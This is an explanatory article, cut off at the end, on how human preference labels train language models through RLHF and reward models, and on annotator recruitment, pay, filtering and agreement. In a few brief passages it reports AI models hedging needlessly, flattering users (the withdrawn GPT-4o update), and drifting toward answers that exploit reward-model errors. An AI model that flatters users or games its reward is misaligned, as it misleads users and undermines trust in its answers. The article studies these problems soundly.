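# Quality and independence of human preference labels used to train AI systems

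## What is a preference label, and how does it train a model?

A preference label is a recorded human judgment that one AI response is better than another, or a rating from which developers derive such a judgment. The people who give the labels, called annotators, may be paid contractors, crowdworkers, experts or volunteers. AI companies use the labels to train language models, which write the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the kinds of responses that annotators prefer.

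A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and then to imitate example answers that people have written. Annotators then compare the model's answers to produce preference labels, which are used mostly for qualities that nobody can check against an answer key. Tests can show whether a program works, for example, but no such test can show which of two short poems about a goldfish is better (the poem example is from Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people can often choose between two candidate answers when they would struggle to write an ideal one.

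The modern form of the method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used it to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari video games. Contractors watched pairs of one- or two-second clips and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds on average. About an hour of this feedback could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI then used the method to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow many kinds of written instructions (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger but had not had this training. Developers still use such labels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among its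 training materials, as does Google's 2026 summary of Gemini training data.

### One comparison from start to finish

PRISM is a public dataset of people's judgments on answers from many language models. In one conversation, which Liu, Shi and Sun use as their running example, a user asked who the president of South Africa is. The model Flan-T5-XXL answered only with the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions can change and that the user should check recent sources. The person comparing the two answers preferred GPT-4's.

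The training data for this comparison consist of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but not the reason for the choice. The person may have known that Ramaphosa had replaced Zuma, liked the advice to check, or simply thought a full paragraph looked better than two words. Some annotators also mark how much better one answer is, for instance on an eight-point scale, but according to Lambert, almost everyone reduces these marks to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

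The developer next trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a score predicting how well people would like it. The developer usually builds this model by replacing the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number. The scores are meaningless at first, but training on thousands of comparisons adjusts the model so that chosen responses score higher than rejected ones. These adjustments act on features that many responses share, so the trained model can also score responses that no annotator has read.

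In the last stage the annotators drop out. The language model writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this stage of InstructGPT, without a single human label. Developers also subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model, so that training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

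where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the model's responses have moved, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The reward model is only an approximation, and without the penalty the language model can drift towards answers that score well because the reward model is wrong about them.

A label therefore affects the finished language model only through what the reward model learns from it. From a label preferring GPT-4's answer, the reward model could learn to give higher scores to correct names, cautious phrasing, long answers or some mixture of these, depending on the rest of the data. For example, OpenAI told the contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT to reward epistemic humility (openness about what one does not know), and the trained model sometimes hedged on simple questions that had a clear answer. The InstructGPT team suspected that the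 contractors had tended to reward hedging and that the reward model had learned to do the same.

### From choices to scores

To get from choices to scores, developers need a formula that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If rA and rB are the scores of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

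Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. If A scores 1 point higher than B, its predicted chance of winning is 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The gap in scores can also be calculated from annotators' choices, because it equals the natural logarithm of the odds. If annotators choose A three times as often as B, the odds are 3 to 1 and the implied gap is ln 3, or about 1.1.

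The predicted preference depends only on the difference between two answers' reward scores, so scores of 1 and 0 give the same prediction as scores of 101 and 100. A reward score therefore has no natural zero and does not measure how good an answer is in absolute terms. OpenAI had to set the zero by convention, shifting InstructGPT's reward scores so that the example answers its contractors had written averaged 0.

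The scores come from minimizing a loss, a number that is large when the model's predictions fit the labels badly. For one label it is

loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

and training lowers the average over all labels. Suppose the reward model currently puts A ahead of B by 1. A label for A then costs 0.31 and a label for B costs 1.31. If four annotators compare the pair and three choose A, the average loss is 0.69 with no gap, 0.56 with a gap of ln 3 and 0.63 with a gap of 2. The minimum lies at exactly ln 3, where the predicted share of 75% matches the observed one. A wider gap would fit the three majority labels better, but it would raise the cost of the fourth by more.

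Real datasets seldom have four labels for one pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with public chatbot rankings, which use the same formula. One such ranking used more than 1.7 million comparisons to score 130 chatbots. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, which is far too little data to estimate its score separately. The reward model has to infer the score from comparisons of other responses with similar features. So when it predicts that 73% of people would prefer one answer, usually no group of people has compared those two answers.

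It is also unclear whether the 73% is a share of people or of one person's choices. Sun and colleagues show that the formula follows if every annotator has a fixed bias for or against each response, always chooses accordingly, and these biases vary between annotators in a particular random pattern. They add that it also follows if the randomness is in the act of choosing. In the first case, 73% of people would pick A every time, while in the second, the same person picks A 73% of the time. A developer might want to treat these cases quite differently, but the formula gives both the same score gap.

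Developers can also train without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the same labels and Bradley-Terry loss, but replaces each response's score with how much more probable the response is under the language model being trained than under the starting model. Training then directly raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones.

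People may not choose in the way the Bradley-Terry formula describes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists it as one of several models of human choice. An older model, by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, assumes that the random part of a choice follows a bell-shaped distribution, which gives slightly different probabilities. Christiano and colleagues modified the formula to assume a 10% chance that an annotator answers at random, because people still make mistakes however large the gap between two options. But a reward model arguably only needs to put responses in the right order, and Sun and colleagues argue that both Bradley-Terry and a simpler classifier can do that.

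The reply works only if there is a right order to find. Suppose three annotators rank three responses as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each annotator is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this pattern, called a Condorcet cycle. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model can represent a group's majority preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. They also prove that, under a standard model of random rankings, a cycle becomes nearly certain as the number of possible responses grows. This second result depends on the random model and doesn't measure how often cycles occur among real annotators. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), citing older psychological work, notes that a single person's choices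 can also form a cycle, for instance when a different quality decides each comparison.

### What developers assume about the labels

Developers who train on preference labels rely on four assumptions, whichever formula they use: people have a preference between the two responses, the task captures it, one person's label can stand in for another's, and any remaining errors are unrelated to each other.

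The assumption that an annotator has a preference is easy to overlook, because one who has none will usually click on something anyway. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, based on whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF data reflect genuine preferences, found likely cases of both in PRISM. One annotator rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a routine offer of help, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. *Position* classes this as a non-attitude, since there is little in a greeting to have a view about, although carelessness could produce the same ratings. Another annotator gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer on whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model. That looks more like a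 constructed preference, because the answer can seem balanced or evasive depending on which thought comes first.

A label may fail to capture an annotator's preference, even a firm one. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. If each applies their own reading consistently, their labels will conflict even if they would agree about which answer is more informative and which is more supportive. A developer who sees only their choices will think they have different values when they only interpret the word differently.

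The standard formula gives each response a single score and has no term for who is judging, so it treats annotators as interchangeable. Cost also encourages developers to treat them this way. OpenAI had a team of about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, but it collected only one label for most comparisons to save money. InstructGPT's developers wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to human values at large. More pairwise labels would not fully solve this problem. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that when annotators fall into types with different preferences, developers cannot identify the mix of types from pairwise choices alone and need rankings of three or more responses.

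Large datasets are attractive because errors in different directions cancel out, but this fails when the errors have a common cause. Kaufmann and colleagues describe one such cause, anchoring, in which annotators who learn of each other's answers drift towards them.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that these assumptions plausibly hold when one response is clearly better, and the question about South Africa's president is close to that. They doubt the assumptions more on harm, political neutrality, emotional support and other matters on which people differ or have not made up their minds.

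### Three questions about quality

The term "label quality" conflates three separate properties. A label is consistent if the same annotator would choose the same way again and other annotators would agree. It is independent if it does not depend on other people's labels or on how the developer asked, including the order of the answers and the wording of the instructions. It expresses a considered judgment if the annotator holds that judgment after having the relevant facts, time to think and a chance to hear objections.

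Suppose an annotator comparing the two answers about South Africa doesn't know who the president is, and picks GPT-4's because it is longer and sounds careful. She would pick it again if she saw the pair next month, so her label is consistent. If nine colleagues use the same shortcut, all ten agree, but their labels carry little more information than one, because the same habit produced them all. None of the labels is a considered judgment either, since nobody looked up the president. The shortcut happens to lead to the right answer here, but if the longer answer had named Zuma and the two-word reply had named Ramaphosa, all ten would have picked the wrong one.

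## Who gives the labels, and how are they collected?

AI developers often find annotators through another company. Some use freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), while others pay a data vendor such as Scale AI to recruit and manage people. Developers say little about how they find annotators for their current commercial models, but detailed accounts exist for four datasets. The two older ones, both from 2022, are OpenAI's InstructGPT data and the Anthropic data that Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The newer ones are *HelpSteer3-Preference* by Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker NVIDIA, and the data behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Skywork AI.

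### Recruiting and screening

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the test OpenAI used to choose its InstructGPT contractors. Researchers labeled a set of prompts and responses, then measured how often each candidate agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better. Candidates also answered delicate prompts, and the researchers graded their answers out of 7. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement and a grade of 6, but treated both cutoffs as flexible.

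Test items with known answers are a common way to catch annotators who are careless or click at random. But when the question is which answer is better, the "known" answer may just be someone else's preference. OpenAI's test probably kept out some careless candidates, but it could also have kept out careful ones who disagreed with the researchers, and the agreement score doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

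Anthropic invited US-based MTurk workers who held the site's "master" qualification, then looked closely at the most active, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers judged these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, because they conjectured that people who wrote well would also be good judges of the answers. They banned a few workers for very poor data but filtered nobody for disagreeing, and later found poor agreement between the workers' labels and their own.

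The number of annotators varies widely across the 2025 datasets. HelpSteer3 used more than 6,400, from 77 countries and regions. Scale AI supplied annotators for general, science and coding questions, and the firm Translated supplied them for languages other than English. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, coding annotators needed experience as software engineers, and multilingual annotators had to be fluent. Skywork used fewer than 20 trained annotators over about nine months, including some of the paper's authors, who worked unpaid to speed up the process.

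An individual's habits affect the data more when the team is small. Anthropic's 20 most active workers each produced about 4% of the data on average, so if one of them favored long answers, that would have affected thousands of labels. A large pool reduces this problem, but its members can still share a background. Of the HelpSteer3 annotators for general questions, 57% were in the United States and 17% in Britain. The coding group was 25% American, 20% Indian and 15% Egyptian. Nineteen of OpenAI's contractors answered a voluntary demographic survey, and about three quarters of them were under 35. The largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

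### Guidelines and the rating screen

Annotators usually receive written instructions on what to reward. OpenAI asked contractors for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, but told them to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished models. A contractor who followed these instructions could therefore have ranked the same two answers differently at the two stages.

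Anthropic largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It told them that lying isn't helpful, but it didn't expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred answers with broken web links.

Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, which run to several pages, annotators first flag tasks to skip, then rate each response from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, complexity of language, wordiness and overall helpfulness. They explain each helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words. They then compare the two responses on a six-point scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with a separate option for "neither response is valid", and justify their choice in 10 to 50 words. They may use a search engine but not a chatbot. These steps make annotators less likely to rely on a careless first impression, but the guidelines also set what annotators should care about.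 For example, coding annotators had to consider whether the code contained enough comments and followed established style, whether or not they cared about these things themselves.

For each pair of responses, Skywork first had a language model write down how objective and how controversial the question was, what qualities a good answer should have, and a guideline for choosing. Annotators checked this material and used it to judge the pair. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could also consult chatbots, as long as they made the final decision themselves. The resulting labels therefore reflect which response meets the criteria more than which one the annotator likes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* acknowledges that annotators in most other projects give their own preferences, and that using criteria set in advance may miss minority views.

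The rating screen also affects what a label means. OpenAI's contractors rated each response from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about its faults, and then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. These comparisons overlap heavily because someone who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C. When OpenAI shuffled them together as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted, learning quirks of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. OpenAI fixed this by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together.

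About 80% of the prompts in OpenAI's reward-model training set came from its customers, so contractors had to guess what somebody else had wanted. Anthropic's workers judged answers to their own requests. They chatted with the model, saw two replies at each turn, and carried on the conversation from the one they chose. For the harmlessness data, though, Anthropic asked them to provoke the model and pick the *more* harmful reply. Bai and colleagues came to think this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have people choose the better reply.

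Annotators may also use the same scale differently depending on who manages them. In HelpSteer3, scores from Scale AI's annotators cluster around "better" for one response or the other, while scores from Translated's annotators cluster near a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments. They also note that the multilingual prompts, which Translated's annotators handled, may have been easier, making the two responses closer in quality. Because the vendors worked on different prompts, we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

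### What the filters remove

Developers discard some of the labels they collect before training. OpenAI encouraged ties where responses seemed equally good, but dropped those ties before training. Anthropic dropped every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference, and weighted the rest equally.

HelpSteer3 has the most elaborate filter. Each item gets three to five independent labels, on a scale where −3 means the first response is much better and +3 means the second is. The developers discard the item if anyone chose "neither response is valid". Otherwise they keep the three labels that agree most closely. If those three differ by more than 2 points, they discard the item; if not, they average the three and round the result.

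Suppose five annotators give +2, +2, +1, −1 and −3. The three closest labels are +2, +2 and +1, which average 1.67. This rounds to a final label of +2, meaning the second response is better. Two of the five annotators preferred the first response, one of them strongly, but the filter discards their labels. Discarding them makes sense if the two annotators missed a factual error. If they wanted something different from the answer, the filter has turned a 3–2 split into a clear preference. The filter also raises any agreement rate calculated on the remaining labels.

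Some filters apply to questions instead of answers. HelpSteer3 annotators skipped requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, and anything that called for unsafe content, including bias and stereotyping. Skywork gave priority to pairs that a language model had classed as objective and uncontroversial, and discarded pairs that an annotator could not decide on. Both choices make sense for training a reward model, but they leave fewer of the questions on which people's values are most likely to differ.

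| Dataset | Annotators | Labels per item | Basis for judging | Removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 screened contractors | One for most comparisons | Written instructions, which changed during the project | Ties |
| Anthropic (2022) | MTurk and Upwork workers, about 20 of them dominant | One, from the person chatting | Mostly the worker's own intuition | Weakest preferences |
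| HelpSteer3 (2025) | More than 6,400, many of them specialists | Three to five | Detailed guidelines and web search | Outlying labels, items with large disagreements, ties |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) | Fewer than 20, including authors | Not stated | A guideline for each pair, web search and AI tools | Pairs the annotator could not decide |

### Labels from users and voters

Developers also collect judgments from people they do not hire. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of feedback features in chatbots, reports that in May 2023 ChatGPT users could give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, add a comment, and tick boxes based on the idea that an answer should be helpful, honest and harmless. OpenAI used answers that users had flagged as non-factual, along with further labeled comparisons, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less prone than GPT-3.5 to invent facts.

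Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down know what they wanted from the answer, while a contractor often has to guess. But each click rates only one answer, so the developer has to find or create something to compare it with. Users also choose when to click, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. A thumbs-up also doesn't show that the answer was true. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and it named thumbs data as one of the contributing causes of the flattery.

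Public comparison sites collect votes that are closer to ordinary preference labels. On LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The votes mainly serve to rank chatbots, but researchers also use them to test reward models. One such test contains 16,000 pairs from the site. In Skywork's comparison, the best earlier open reward models agreed with the voters on only about 64% of these pairs, although several of those models scored above 90% on RewardBench, an older benchmark.

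Careless voting could explain part of that gap, since nobody screens the visitors or tells them what to reward. It can't explain all of it, because Skywork's strongest model later reached about 80%, which would be impossible if the votes were mostly random. The earlier models had apparently failed to capture much of what visitors liked. A reward model can thus predict one group's preferences well and another's badly.

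### Working conditions

How much annotators are paid, and on what basis, varies widely. Skywork estimates that each label cost between $0.10 and $0.70 and took between ten seconds and five minutes. Anthropic paid many Upwork workers by the hour and MTurk workers by the task. It found that hourly pay made it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations, while the MTurk workers produced data much faster. That was an impression from running the project, and the two groups may have differed in ways other than pay.

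The most detailed recent survey is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America's branch for Alphabet workers and the advocacy group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. The median wage was $15 an hour. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. Among workers who had a target time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the work accurately. And 87% said they were regularly assigned tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

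The union campaigns on behalf of these workers, and its sample may overrepresent people with grievances. The survey also covers data work in general, including rating search results, so its percentages do not describe preference labeling alone.

Highly qualified annotators report some of the same problems. In 2026 the news outlet bianet interviewed a communications expert, under the pseudonym Victoria, who had worked for a leading AI laboratory through a broker. She said the client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay when she ran over, while the number of workers on the project tripled. Her work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours over her last two weeks. Team leaders rarely answered questions about the changing grading criteria, and colleagues worried that a single low rating would end their contracts. Another worker, whom the article calls Deniz, lost a two-year project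 with the Russian company Yandex when his whole team of 30 was dismissed from it by email. He had otherwise found the team leaders supportive.

*Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essay by the model trainer circe, describes a friend who worked for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. He did two hours of unpaid onboarding, earned nothing when the model solved his question too easily, and eventually lost his account without a specific explanation. The essay shows how platforms can treat even workers with scarce skills, but it is one friend's sympathetic account, and the work was correcting mathematical reasoning, not comparing answers.

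Employers and vendors describe better conditions. Of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's anonymous survey, 17 agreed that their pay was fair and none disagreed, though about a third found the work repetitive. According to Wang and colleagues, Scale AI adjusts pay to skills and local living costs and offers a hotline for complaints, while active annotators at Translated earn at least their local minimum wage. Both accounts may be accurate, since a small team in contact with the researchers has a different job from a worker competing for tasks on a crowded platform. However, bianet reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to a $12.5 million settlement over claims that included unpaid waiting time, which casts some doubt on the company's assurances.

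These conditions could easily affect judgments. An annotator with too little time can't look up facts and will probably rely on what she can see at a glance, such as length or a confident tone. An annotator who fears losing access to work over one low rating has a reason to guess what the reviewer wants. If the criteria change from one week to the next, the labels from those weeks will be inconsistent even if everyone is careful.

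None of these worker accounts compares labels made under different conditions, so none shows that the conditions changed the labels. The nearest thing to an experiment comes from Skywork, where the same annotators labeled three similar sets of data with different amounts of help. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had guidelines for each pair, and 3.2 points when they had search and AI tools as well. This suggests that cutting the time for checking would lower label quality, but Skywork did not vary time limits, pay or job security. In the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) lists related open questions, including whether preferences given at work match those of ordinary users and whether repetitive labeling shifts a person's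 preferences.

### Where human labels still enter training

Developers now have several substitutes for human labels. A language model can compare answers, which is called AI feedback. Developers can also write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, and have a model grade answers against it. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result.

Skywork trained its reward models on 26 million pairs. Its annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 over nine months, which is less than half a percent of the pairs. Human filtering of new data still improved the reward model by 2.3 points in an early round, while filtering with language models alone improved it by only 0.1. Those language models were of the GPT-4o generation, however, and are now well out of date. The experiment with different amounts of help also showed that most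 of the gain from human work came when people had guidelines and could check facts and code, and that their unaided preferences added much less.

Documents from the leading laboratories confirm that people still provide preference labels, but not how much these labels matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the ways workers on data platforms help improve its models, alongside safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The description covers Anthropic's models in general and doesn't specify whether the selections train a reward model. Google's documents list human-preference data among the training materials for Gemini.

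OpenAI is vaguer. It says in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 that training data include information that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, mentions interactions with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, synthetic data, and data that OpenAI, its vendors and experienced professionals created. It doesn't mention preference labels, but they could fall under several of these headings, so the omission isn't evidence that OpenAI has stopped using them.

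Spending on human data is an unreliable measure of how many preference labels laboratories collect. bianet reports that Mercor, one of the largest brokers of expert annotators, had annualized gross revenue of about $2 billion by June 2026. But experts on such platforms also write prompts, evaluate a model's reasoning and correct its mistakes. A laboratory could therefore spend more on human data every year while collecting fewer preference labels.

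In these documents, Anthropic and OpenAI do not disclose how many preference labels they use, how many people give them, what instructions those people receive, or which labels they filter out. They also don't disclose how much weight a human label carries compared with an AI judge or an automatic check. Without the instructions, outsiders can't test whether a model behaves as its annotators were told it should. Lambert points out that although OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave, outsiders don't know exactly how it translates into instructions for annotators. Outside researchers studying the reliability of preference labels therefore have to rely largely on public datasets, whose annotators and rules may differ from those behind the most widely used models.

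## How well do annotators agree with each other and with themselves?

To check whether preference labels are consistent, researchers can have several people judge the same pair of responses, which measures inter-annotator agreement, or show one person the same pair again later, which measures test-retest reliability. Most published evidence is about agreement between people, since few preference datasets include planned repeats.

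### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. It overstates consistency, because two people who clicked without reading would still agree on some items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two annotators judge two batches of 100 pairs, and every pair has a longer and a shorter answer. They disagree on 20 pairs in each batch, and each annotator picks the longer answer in half of those.

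| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick the longer answer | 40 | 70 |
| Both pick the shorter answer | 40 | 10 |
| They disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.38 |

In batch 2, each annotator picks the longer answer in 80 of 100 pairs. If they picked at these rates without reading, they would both choose the longer answer in 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8) and the shorter one in 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree 68% of the time by chance. Kappa also depends on how the researcher codes the choices. If the answers appear in random order and the researcher records "left" or "right" instead of "longer" or "shorter", the same choices in batch 2 give a chance agreement of about 50% and a higher kappa of 0.60.

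For rating scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. In the quadratic version, a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. Krippendorff's alpha extends the same idea to any number of annotators.

### Agreement in preference datasets

In 2022, OpenAI reported that its InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, and that a second group, whose labels it had not used for training, agreed on about 77%. Anthropic reported the same year that its researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.46, 0.54 and 0.26.

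In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two later datasets that kept each annotator's label. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3, has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

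Agreement rates are a poor basis for ranking these datasets. OpenAI compared contractors with one another, while Anthropic compared workers with researchers, who may have had different standards. Pairs also differ in difficulty, since annotators disagree more about two answers of similar quality than about a good answer and a bad one. Filtering also affects the rates. NVIDIA left pairs with high disagreement out of the original HelpSteer2 release, and Zhang and colleagues put them back.

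The treatment of ties can change measured agreement even more. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, human annotators did not contradict each other in 90% of comparisons but agreed exactly in only 44%, and a summary could report either figure as "human agreement". Much of the difference comes from comparisons where one annotator declared a tie and the other picked a winner.

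Agreement also depends on the task. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers 14 studies in which people coded texts for some concept. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.61 in the seven studies with higher agreement and 0.28 in the other seven. A kappa of 0.3 could therefore result from poor annotation or from a hard task.

### What disagreement can mean

How a developer should handle disagreement depends on its cause. If one annotator misread an answer, collecting more labels will usually outvote the mistake. If the prompt is ambiguous, the developer can clarify it or train the model to ask. If annotators understand "helpful" differently, the developer needs to rewrite the instructions. But if annotators have different values, better instructions will not make them agree, and a majority vote overrules some of them.

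Careful people can disagree even on questions that look objective. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, give an example from a standard test of logical inference. 100 annotators read that technological advances generally come in waves, and judged whether it follows that advances in electronics do too. 82 said that it follows, 17 said that it neither follows nor conflicts, and one saw a contradiction. The answer depends on whether a general statement about technology covers electronics. Xu and colleagues argue that developers should preserve such disagreement for its own sake, but they accept that nobody can yet reliably separate it from error.

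Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement by reading pairs of responses on which annotators diverged. They identified ten possible causes from 100 pairs in each dataset, and three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each. A pair could have several causes. Length was the most common, in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Format was a cause in 20% and 32% respectively, and ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%. One ambiguous prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One response described the server's virtues in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Factual errors and other plain failures appeared in 14% and 24% of the pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotator mistakes.

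The method does not fully support this conclusion. The researchers inferred causes from the texts without asking the annotators, and they coded only pairs on which people had disagreed. Many pairs on which annotators agree also differ in length, so a difference in length may not be what caused a disagreement. A careless click would not be visible in the text, and a researcher looking for an explanation would probably name whatever difference was. The three coders agreed moderately about causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. The study does show that many disagreements have a reasonable explanation other than error, but the share of true errors could be higher than its figures suggest.

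Annotators may sometimes disagree because they rank the same principles differently. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, imagine a user who feels tired and cannot concentrate. An annotator who puts accuracy first might favor an answer that lists serious possible illnesses, while one who most wants to reduce anxiety might favor reassurance, even if both believe in accuracy, reassurance and referring people to doctors. The label would not show which principle decided the choice. Buyl and colleagues also studied two publicly available safety datasets, one of them Anthropic's, and report that annotators were often arbitrary in deciding which principle should prevail. If so, some of their choices do not reflect a settled ranking of principles.

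Researchers can also look for value differences by testing whether people's backgrounds predict their judgments. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 to 100. Features of the requests, such as a risk to children, explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the statistical model included combinations of traits. Li and colleagues note that most of the variation lay between requests, which limits how much traits could explain. Some of the disagreement is therefore systematic, but the rest could reflect either personal values that the questionnaires missed or inconsistency, and researchers can't tell which because each person rated each request only once.

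### When several answers are acceptable

Two annotators may also disagree because neither has much preference between the answers. If both are indifferent but must choose one, they will pick different answers about half the time, which will look like a conflict of preferences. Xu and colleagues therefore separate shared indifference from real disagreement.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed Malaysian participants three AI responses to each prompt and asked whether each response was acceptable, rather than forcing a choice between them. The prompts covered religion, language, work and other contested local subjects. Participants could accept all three responses or none, and wrote a short reason each time. The final data covered 20 participants and 107 prompts, with three people judging the responses to each prompt. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses were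 each acceptable to two or more of the three judges. Chua and colleagues call the other accepted responses a "hidden consensus" that developers discard when they keep only the preferred one.

The 79% is weaker evidence of consensus than it seems, because chance alone would produce almost the same figure. Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If three people each accepted responses at random at that rate, a given response would win a majority 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have two or more majority-backed responses. Under the stricter count, 21.5% of prompts had two or more unanimously accepted responses, against about 18% by chance. Chua and colleagues checked whether participants who accepted more responses chose less popular ones, and found no such relationship. That result does not show that the choices of either the generous or the strict participants reflected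 a shared view.

They also found that individual participants accepted more than one response to the same prompt in 70% of cases, a result that does not depend on consensus between participants. The written reasons suggest that people had thought about their judgments. On showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, all three judges accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. A forced choice would have recorded a winner and a loser even for people who were content with either answer. A preference label can therefore make a mild ranking between two good answers look like the rejection of one, though this result does not separate error from differences in values.

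### Asking the same person twice

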